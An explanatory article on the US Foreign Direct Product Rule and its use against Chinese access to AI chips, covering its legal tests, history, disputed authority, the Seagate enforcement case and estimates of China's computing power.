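# The Foreign Direct Product Rule and US Export Controls on AI Chips

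## How does the rule reach a chip made outside the United States?

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is a set of provisions in United States export control law that bring certain foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction because they were produced using American technology or software. This applies even if the goods contain no American parts and never pass through the United States. The first version dates from 1959 and had a narrow purpose. Since 2020 the US government has added several more, aimed mainly at China, first at the telecommunications company Huawei and then at the country's supply of artificial intelligence (AI) chips and chipmaking machines.

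The rule matters for AI because most AI chips are made outside the United States. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD usually design AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. The high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. A finished accelerator can travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so a control that applied only at the US border would not cover it.

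American companies are much harder to avoid further up the supply chain. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a US-based business of Germany's Siemens supply most of the software for designing advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, also American, make machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is another large supplier. A leading-edge factory needs machines from nearly all of these companies, and under the FDPR that dependence is a ground for US jurisdiction.

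### Basic terms

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under a 2018 statute. An item "subject to the EAR" falls within US export jurisdiction, which means that BIS can require a licence, or government permission for a particular transaction. Many of these items can be sent to most countries without one. Items remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country, so a shipment from one foreign country to another, called a reexport, can also need a licence.

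Whether the rule reaches a foreign-made chip depends largely on three lists. The first gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The first digit shows the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security) and the letter shows the kind of item (A for finished goods, B for production equipment, D for software, E for technology). Items without their own entry are classed as EAR99. In the second list, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, which comes up most often here, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The third, the Entity List, names foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence, and numbered footnotes attach particular FDP rules to some of them.

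### The direct product test

The rule's legal text is section 734.9 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (15 CFR 734.9). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a company outside the United States has to check the American input, the resulting product, and the product's destination or buyer. If all of these match one of the FDP rules, the product is subject to the EAR, and the company then has to determine separately whether the transaction needs a licence.

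An American input can count in two ways. The simpler is that the item is itself the "direct product" of listed technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of every version in force that December, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software. A chip layout drawn with American design software clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether the physical chip is also an "immediate" product of that software.

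The difficulty rarely matters for chips, because they can also qualify based on the plant that produces them. An item qualifies if it comes from a complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. So a single essential etching machine or tester, built with American technology, can bring everything that passes through it under the rule. Under the chip-related rules, it doesn't matter whether the manufacturer built that machine in California or Malaysia.

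The list of qualifying inputs is broad. Paragraph (h) of the section, the advanced computing FDP rule, had 19 ECCN entries for software and technology in the November 2024 text and has 27 in the December 2024 table. Several, such as 3D991 and 3E991, cover fairly ordinary electronics software and know-how that the United States otherwise controls only lightly.

The inputs are similar across the versions that matter for chips. The versions differ in the products they cover and in where, or to whom, those products are going:

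| FDP rule (paragraph of 734.9) | Foreign-made item covered | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
| National security (b) | Items under national security controls | China, Russia and other listed countries |
| Entity List footnote 1 (e)(1) | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List footnote 4 (e)(2) | Any item | Parties with a footnote 4 designation |
| Entity List footnote 5 (e)(3) | Specified chipmaking equipment | Parties with a footnote 5 designation |
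| Advanced computing (h) | AI chips, computers containing them and some related technology | Worldwide since January 2025 |
| Supercomputer (i) | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment (k) | Specified advanced equipment | Macau and Country Group D:5 |

"Any item" in the table still means any item that passes the input test. Most of these rules also depend on "knowledge" of where the item is going or who will get it. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to check. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) may know its own machines well but know little about its customers' customers. BIS therefore offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or buyers. The certificate is voluntary,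 and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence.

### Why a count of American content would miss the chip

The EAR also cover foreign-made goods through the separate de minimis rule, which is based on the value of controlled American content in a product. The usual threshold is 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for a few destinations under embargo or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and zero for certain sensitive items.

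A $200,000 server built outside the United States for a Chinese customer stays below the threshold if it contains $30,000 of controlled American components, a share of 15 per cent. If it contains $60,000 of them, the share is 30 per cent and the server is subject to the EAR. An accelerator made in Taiwan may have an American share close to zero, because the silicon, the packaging and perhaps the memory all come from Asia. The software used to lay out its circuits and the machines used to etch them do not count, however much they cost, because neither is inside the chip.

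The direct product test does not depend on value. A foreign manufacturer can get below the de minimis threshold by buying parts elsewhere, but it can avoid the FDPR only by replacing its production tools, which for advanced chips could mean re-equipping a factory. An item is subject to the EAR if it meets either test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions* includes flowcharts to help foreign companies work out whether an item is covered.

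### One accelerator, several buyers

In a hypothetical case, a company outside the United States designs an accelerator, a Taiwanese foundry makes it, and a cloud company in Beijing buys it. No party to the sale is American. The chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

The inputs qualify easily. The designer used American software, and the foundry's production line includes American etching and inspection machines, which would be enough on their own.

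The next step is to classify the chip. BIS measures AI chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For this accelerator, that is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more belongs in ECCN 3A090.a. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 can also belong there if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, which stops designers from splitting one large chip into several small ones. At 8,000, the accelerator is a 3A090 item, which paragraph (h) covers. Because it is also destined for China, it is subject to the EAR.

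Whoever ships the accelerator from Taiwan to China now needs a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one for 3A090 chips going there. For years BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, so this one would almost certainly have failed. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau to case-by-case review. BIS will weigh the application on its facts if the accelerator meets the policy's conditions, and will probably refuse it otherwise.

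A slower chip would be classified differently. One that performs 125 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 1,000, which is too low for any of the processor entries in 3A090. Paragraph (h) then doesn't apply, even though the chip was made with the same American machines and is going to the same buyer. Other FDP rules still might. The supercomputer rule, for example, covers a chip at any level of performance if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

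An ordinary sale of the original chip to a German company fell outside paragraph (h) as it stood in November 2024. The paragraph now applies worldwide, so the chip is subject to the EAR, but the German company generally needs no licence. It would need one if its ultimate parent were headquartered in China, because BIS goes by the parent's headquarters as well as the subsidiary's location. A sale to a Malaysian company has required a licence since November 2026, when BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia and four other countries because, it said, chips sent there too often end up elsewhere.

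In the last case, the weak chip is sold to a buyer on the Entity List, and whether the chip is covered depends on the footnote in the buyer's listing. If the buyer has a footnote 4 designation, the chip is covered regardless of its performance, since the footnote 4 rule applies to any item that passes the input test. That rule also applies if the listed party is only an intermediary, or if the chip will go into equipment that the listed party has ordered. A footnote 5 designation would not bring in the weak chip, because the footnote 5 rule covers only chipmaking equipment. A listing with no footnote would not bring it in either, because it restricts only items already subject to the EAR.

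### How the rule grew

The 1959 rule survives as the national security FDP rule in paragraph (b). Its three conditions show that it was meant to be narrow. The input must be US-origin technology or software sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the foreign recipient about where the input and anything made with it will go. The product must itself be under national security controls, and the destination must be one of a limited set of countries. A phone chip for a Chinese company would normally fail the first two conditions. In the 2010s BIS added parallel rules, also narrow, for military and spacecraft items.

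BIS broke with this pattern because of Huawei. It had put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing restricted only items already subject to the EAR, so TSMC could keep making chips designed by Huawei's engineers. In May 2020 BIS wrote an FDP rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The rule listed many fairly ordinary inputs and did not require the product itself to be controlled. It covered only items that came from Huawei's designs, so the company could still buy standard chips from others. In August 2020 BIS removed that limit and extended the rule to any item that met the input test if Huawei was a party to the transaction or the item was going into Huawei's products. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a practitioner's history, describes the targeting of one company as new and as the model for what BIS later did to other Chinese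 organisations.

In February 2022, BIS gathered the FDP rules into section 734.9. They had previously been split between a list of general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2022), the move clarified that the rules determine whether an item is within the scope of the EAR. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *BIS Further Expanded the Application of Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022), also interpreted the rewrite as an expansion. It said BIS had dropped the words "US-origin" from the factory part of the Huawei rule, which would have extended the rule to plants built with some foreign technology. But the words appear in PocketLaw's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a copy of the section as amended to April 2022, and in the official text of November 2024, so the wider reading did not last, if it was ever right.

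Later that month, within a day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, BIS announced two rules for Russia and Belarus. One applied to whole countries and covered nearly everything on the US control list. BIS had previously applied a rule covering a broad range of products only to a single company.

The October 2022 rules applied both methods to Chinese computing. Under the advanced computing FDP rule, any sufficiently powerful chip bound for China was subject to the EAR, whether or not the buyer was on a list. The supercomputer rule was based on end use. Footnote 4 extended the Huawei method to Chinese organisations that BIS linked to advanced computing and weapons programmes. BIS's stated aim was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modelling.

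A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 threshold had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a powerful chip with a slower connection could fall below it. The new threshold used total processing performance and performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country.

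After covering the chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to the machines that make them in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created the equipment rule in paragraph (k) and the footnote 5 rule, and added high-bandwidth memory to the controls under 3A090.c. A companion rule put 140 entities on the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

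These equipment rules contain the broadest version of the factory test. A specified machine can qualify just because it contains a product of a plant that qualifies. Most chipmaking machines contain chips, and most chip factories use American equipment. A Dutch or Japanese machine could therefore be subject to the EAR because of an ordinary controller chip, even if its manufacturer used no American technology to build the machine itself. BIS exempted shipments from some allied countries from the resulting licence requirements. By the middle of that December, section 734.9 contained twelve FDP rules, including one for Iran.

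### The AI Diffusion Rule and the text now in force

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. It also placed a similar control on the weights of some AI models, which are the numerical values a model learns in training. BIS justified the rule's worldwide reach partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls.

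A worldwide licence requirement would have had little effect on chips made in Taiwan unless those chips were subject to the EAR worldwide. BIS therefore expanded the destination part of paragraph (h) from a list of countries and buyers to the whole world. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) noted that the new licence requirement extended to items caught by the advanced computing FDP rule.

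Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, with some doubt about which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) resolved that doubt on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the rule, and added new controls on remote access to chips in data centres.

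Paragraph (h) still has worldwide reach. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), called it "a major development" that BIS had repealed the framework but kept this scope and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Older copies of the regulation are misleading. One on BIS's website is labelled as current but was last updated on 1 November 2024. It still has the old list of destinations and lacks the equipment rules.

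Under the surviving scope, an advanced accelerator made in Taiwan with American tools is now subject to the EAR wherever it goes, though most sales to companies in allied countries need no licence. The new requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on that scope. Under the old text, a Taiwanese shipment to an ordinary Malaysian buyer would have been outside paragraph (h), so the requirement would not have applied to it. The November rule also allows the Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Adding a country would require no change to the FDPR for chips already within paragraph (h).

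## What legal authority does the rule rest on, and is it disputed?

BIS has fairly secure authority under US law for the rule, partly because Congress has left the courts little room to review it. The rule's basis in international law is weaker, and specialists disagree about whether its broadest versions have any basis there.

### The Export Control Reform Act

BIS writes the FDP rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019). The central provision, section 4812(a)(1) of title 50, directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether "by United States ...".

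Congress expressly authorised the regulation of foreign companies, but not the control of foreign-made goods on the ground that they were made with American tools. The Act contains no direct product test and doesn't define when an item is subject to US jurisdiction. Its definition of a reexport covers only items that already fall under the Act's controls. BIS has filled these gaps with its own regulations.

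The Act's history gives BIS some support. The EAR already contained the 1959 rule when Congress passed the Act, and a transition clause kept existing regulations in force until the government changed them. Congress also amended section 4812 in December 2022, two months after BIS issued the advanced computing FDP rule, but left the wording on jurisdiction unchanged, as a comparison with the 2024 text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* confirms. In a case brought by FedEx, the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the Act had "legislatively confirmed" the Commerce Department's long-standing authority over sensitive exports. None of this amounts to approval of a rule as broad as the Huawei rule, which didn't exist in 2018.

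BIS can also rely on a catch-all power to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless some other law forbids it. However, under the Act's statements of policy, the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, weigh their effect on US technological leadership, and confine unilateral controls to specific security and foreign policy interests. These limits would seriously constrain BIS if a court could enforce them.

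### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general US statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. An agency normally has to propose a rule, take public comments and, if someone sues, show that the rule is reasonable and within its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts almost everything BIS does from these requirements. BIS can therefore issue an FDP rule without first proposing it or taking public comments, although the President must notify two congressional committees beforehand.

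A company can still ask a court to find that BIS acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but such claims rarely succeed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List over forced labour. The Act tells the Commerce Department to list foreign parties that pose a threat of the kind covered by a provision on weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a separate policy clause, so the mill argued that BIS had no power to list it on human rights grounds.

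The judges held that the catch-all power was broad enough. They required the mill to identify a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and found that it could not derive one from ordinary rules of interpretation, though those rules can settle a close case. They also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs and security, and repeated an older description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The ruling only denied a preliminary injunction and did not involve the FDPR, but a challenge to the FDPR in the same court would have to overcome it.

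In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers this a particular concern for agencies like BIS, which relies on the broad term "national security" to justify additions to the Entity List. The danger to BIS is probably smaller than it looks, because Chevron governed ordinary review, which the Act excludes, and the Changji judges described *ultra vires* review as even more favourable to the agency.

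The drone maker DJI could raise more claims when it sued over a different list, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. It claimed, among other things, that the department lacked evidence and had not explained itself adequately. The Export Control Reform Act bars a company on the Entity List from bringing such claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. In August the D.C. Circuit (2026) reversed part of a ruling against DJI and sent the case back.

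### Has the rule outgrown the Act?

In *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Teter disputes BIS's legal authority for the Entity List rules, which let BIS control a harmless product because of who is buying it. Teter largely accepts the rules that cover only listed products, including the one for advanced chips. The main control on AI accelerators would therefore remain even if this argument succeeded completely.

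Teter reads the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to mean that Congress let the President control only items over which the country already had jurisdiction. Under a principle from an 1804 case, *Charming Betsy*, US courts read an unclear statute so that it doesn't conflict with international law. On this reading, if international law lets a state control sales between foreigners only for genuine security reasons, BIS can't stop a French company from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker. The law professor William Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, interprets similar words in the US emergency powers statute the same way.

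This is a defensible reading of an undefined phrase, but a court would probably reject it. *Charming Betsy* is a tool for resolving ambiguity, and the Changji judges found such tools too weak to establish a clear prohibition. Teter tries to distinguish that case by arguing that the Act at least mentions human rights among its purposes, but gives no such support to broad economic embargoes. BIS can defend its AI chip controls better on military grounds than on economic ones, because the Act's purposes include preserving US military superiority and controlling items for military programmes that could threaten the country.

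Teter also overstates the rule's breadth by overlooking that the footnote 5 rule is limited to chipmaking equipment. The evidence of a mixed motive is more troubling for the government. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. That November it suspended the rule for a year in a deal under which China paused its controls on rare earth exports. Teter infers that the government saw the rule as an economic bargaining chip. That is a fair suspicion, though governments also bargain over measures they think important for security, such as arms control.

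Other domestic challenges look no more promising. A company could argue that Congress gave BIS lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it, but statutes rarely fail that test. It could seek compensation for a regulatory taking of its property, but Teter thinks that claim is premature, and it would not remove the rule. Teter also suggests that courts can review civil penalties under the APA, but the provision cited for this, section 4843(c), concerns penalties under the separate anti-boycott law. For export control penalties, the Act guarantees a hearing within the agency and does not mention APA review by a court.

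### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, requires a state to have a "genuine connection" to any conduct it regulates. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) reviews the accepted connections, which can be applied to a foundry in Taiwan that sells a chip to a company in Shanghai.

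Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state can regulate what happens in its territory, including an act that begins abroad and ends inside it. The United States can therefore stop a shipment leaving California, but the foundry makes the chip in Taiwan and delivers it in China.

A state can regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere on the basis of nationality. A company normally has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated. On this basis, Washington can regulate an American designer or engineer who takes part in the sale, but not the foundry. Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of their nationals, mainly in terrorism cases, but this sale has no American victim.

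The effects doctrine covers foreign conduct with direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable consequences in the regulating state. The chip might help a Chinese weapons programme, but that depends on what the buyer and perhaps its customers do later. Teter considers such a link too speculative.

The remaining relevant basis for jurisdiction is the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or another vital interest. The usual examples are espionage, counterfeiting the currency and conspiring to evade immigration law. Whether the principle covers the foundry depends heavily on the chip and the buyer. It is much easier to apply to an accelerator for a military laboratory than to a phone chip for a consumer electronics company.

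This list doesn't include a technology's origin, but it isn't closed. A defender of the rule can therefore argue that American invention is a genuine connection too, especially since Washington could have refused to supply the technology at all. Opponents can answer that goods and know-how have no nationality, as the European Community argued against the United States in 1982. If they did, a foundry with American, Dutch and Japanese machines might have to obey three foreign governments. The 1959 rule partly avoided this problem because it relied on a written assurance, whereas a foundry that bought an ordinary etching machine before 2020 had generally made no promise about Huawei.

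### Dodge and Voetelink on the protective principle

Dodge does not object to most of the October 2022 controls, because limits on shipments from the United States rest on territory and limits on American engineers rest on nationality. However, he finds that no traditional basis for jurisdiction supports the FDP rules, and he doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection to the United States. He therefore concludes that the rules "arguably" violate international law. He says "arguably" because Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested when he wrote in late 2023, and customary law depends partly on how other states react.

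Voetelink agrees that American technology doesn't have American nationality, but he thinks the protective principle can justify the rules in general. He finds the 1959 rule easy to justify because it covers only security-controlled items. For the Huawei rule, he relies on the US government's own reasons. In 2019 a committee of several departments found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against US security or foreign policy interests. BIS (2023) later cited the "continuing threat" from the company in explaining the August 2020 rule. The fear was that Beijing could use hidden access points in Huawei's equipment to obtain information from American networks, which Voetelink treats as a modern form of espionage.

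That is a good reason to keep Huawei's equipment out of American networks, but a weaker reason to forbid a foundry to sell Huawei a phone chip, because the foundry isn't spying on anyone. To justify that ban, the principle would have to extend to suppliers who strengthen a company that might spy.

Voetelink admits that AI chips are an even harder case, calling China's development of AI "a far cry" from the conduct that the protective principle normally covers. He still thinks BIS's military argument for the 2022 rules is possible, given China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which aims to move civilian technology into the armed forces. His conclusion is a little uneven, because he considers the FDP rules lawful in general but finds some of them, including the 2022 China rules, difficult to reconcile with the principle. He wants the US government to explain more specifically why each extension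 protects its security, because a state that defines its own vital interests can easily abuse the power.

The main legal disagreement is over how far the protective principle extends. Dodge rules it out in one sentence, without argument, while Voetelink treats the range of vital interests as open. Dodge also thinks allied acceptance may count in the rule's favour, whereas Voetelink warns that people can easily mistake a lack of criticism for consent.

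Many of the remaining questions are factual, such as whether a given chip would add to Chinese military power, or how closely a civilian buyer works with the army. The answers will vary by buyer, so a single verdict on the whole FDPR is hard to defend. Both men also wrote before the December 2024 equipment rules, under which the American connection can be one ordinary controller chip.

A foreign government that thought the rule unlawful would struggle to challenge it in court. Teter notes that the International Court of Justice would need US consent to hear the case. World Trade Organization (WTO) judges have shown some willingness to examine security claims. In 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that states must invoke security in good faith and not relabel trade interests as security interests. But the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body,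 so it could appeal a ruling against it and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

### Penalties and the Seagate case

The foundry has strong reasons to obey even if it rejects the legal claim. Under the Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The civil fine for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting or reexporting controlled items, or put it on the Entity List and cut it off from American suppliers. A leading-edge foundry would probably fear losing those suppliers most, since it needs American spare parts, software and service engineers to keep its machines running.

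The threat to cut foreign companies off from American goods is easier to defend legally than the rule itself. Dodge thinks doing so would not breach international law. On that view, Washington could lawfully refuse to supply a foundry that sells to Huawei even if it could not lawfully forbid the sale. But Teter points out that a company would have less to lose if it already had all the American technology it wanted and no property within US reach.

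The best-documented enforcement case is against the disk drive maker Seagate. After BIS widened the Huawei rule in August 2020, the only two other hard drive makers stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue. By BIS's account, Seagate broke the rule 429 times between August 2020 and September 2021, selling Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. It also extended more than $1 billion in credit to Huawei and signed a long-term agreement covering over 5 million drives.

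The drives were ordinary commercial goods, classed as EAR99. BIS's case depended on the factory equipment. International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023) explains that the equipment was itself the direct product of lightly controlled US technology, and that BIS considered it essential to Seagate's plants. That made the equipment a "major component", so the drives were subject to the EAR.

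Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed it was complying with the rule, according to TechYes' *Seagate fined 300 million huawei hdd storage trade restrictions*. Seagate and BIS seem to have disagreed about how much of the production process counts under the rule. BIS's enforcement director said companies must examine the "entire manufacturing process", including the technology behind the essential tools.

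In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which according to BIS was more than twice the profit on the sales. The maximum penalty, set at twice the value of the transactions, would have been at least $2.2 billion. Seagate also accepted audits and a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended provided the company met the terms. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine Largest Penalty Ever Against Seagate* (2023) describes the case as one of the first major enforcement actions under the FDPR.

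No court ruled on BIS's reading. Seagate admitted the conduct and, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Commerce Imposes Largest Ever Penalty for Violations Related to the Entity List*, agreed not to dispute the allegations in public. The case is also an imperfect guide to what would happen to a purely foreign company, because BIS charged a California business along with its Singapore affiliate and so had a nationality link to one of the sellers. A Taiwanese foundry could object that it has no such link, if it were willing to risk its American supplies.

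## Has the rule limited China's access to AI chips?

The FDPR stopped TSMC from openly making chips for Huawei, and together with other controls it has probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have bought. It is harder to tell whether the rule has held back Chinese AI, because Huawei could still get TSMC's chips through another customer, and China could still train good models with fewer chips by using them well or renting more abroad.

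### Huawei before and after 2020

Huawei is the clearest test, because the US government restricted it twice in a year by different methods. TSMC kept supplying Huawei after the Entity List designation of May 2019. Huawei's share of TSMC's revenue rose from about 8 per cent in 2018 to about 14 per cent in 2019, partly because Huawei was stockpiling. After BIS issued the Huawei FDP rule in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders almost immediately and made its last shipments that September. Since the supplier and customer were the same in both cases, the new rule is by far the most likely reason TSMC stopped.

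Huawei relied on its stockpiles for a while, and its revenue still grew slightly in 2020, to 891 billion yuan. In 2021 revenue fell by 29 per cent to 637 billion yuan, and sales in the consumer business, which includes phones, fell by half. Part of the fall came from the sale in November 2020 of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which had been selling roughly 70 million phones a year. Even excluding Honor, Huawei's shipments fell by about four-fifths, from about 170 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Huawei blamed the sale of Honor on a shortage of components, so excluding the brand probably understates the damage.

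The chip cutoff was one cause, but Huawei's new phones had also lacked Google's apps since 2019, which hurt sales outside China. The US government later eased the cutoff by letting Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips to Huawei.

Huawei's return began in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to about 862 billion yuan. The rule had set Huawei back roughly three years in advanced phones, and had given SMIC a large customer that used to prefer TSMC.

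### What Huawei can make now

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Analysts usually compare such chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 per cent at the top of the margin of error. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a lower internal target of up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Huawei's current AI chips have two dies each, so that would be enough for up to 800,000 chips.

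Memory is the tightest limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The remaining 510,000 or so use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and that stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

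SMIC has more room to expand. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. SMIC is limited more by the quality of its process than by its capacity. It can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Production is also slow, taking eight months from blank wafer to finished Ascend chip, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

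### The TSMC dies

Many of these Chinese chips contain processors from Taiwan. Despite the rule, Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis research reported by The Decoder. Huawei got them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after investigators identified one of the diverted dies, according to Particle News. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

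This was a very large leak. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for up to 1.45 million chips. Those chips would equal about 1.1 million H100s, at the conversion rate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. That is more than the central estimates for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025. In practice, Huawei will have got less than 1.1 million H100-equivalents from the dies, because it was short of memory and will have lost some dies in packaging.

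The Huawei rule already covered such dies if the seller had "knowledge" of where they were going, so the failures were in enforcement and in TSMC's checks on its customer. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that the penalty could exceed $1 billion, though the department had not announced one by then.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk tried to estimate all the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. It used sales data where it could. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from a range of assumptions. Its estimates appear below, with the main weakness in the controls that allowed each source of supply.

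| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Thresholds and licensing policy |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Enforcement |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Partly enforcement (the TSMC dies) |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Scope |
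| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author admits that this estimate involves more guesswork. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are rough and could match by chance.

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, and 72 per cent in the US.

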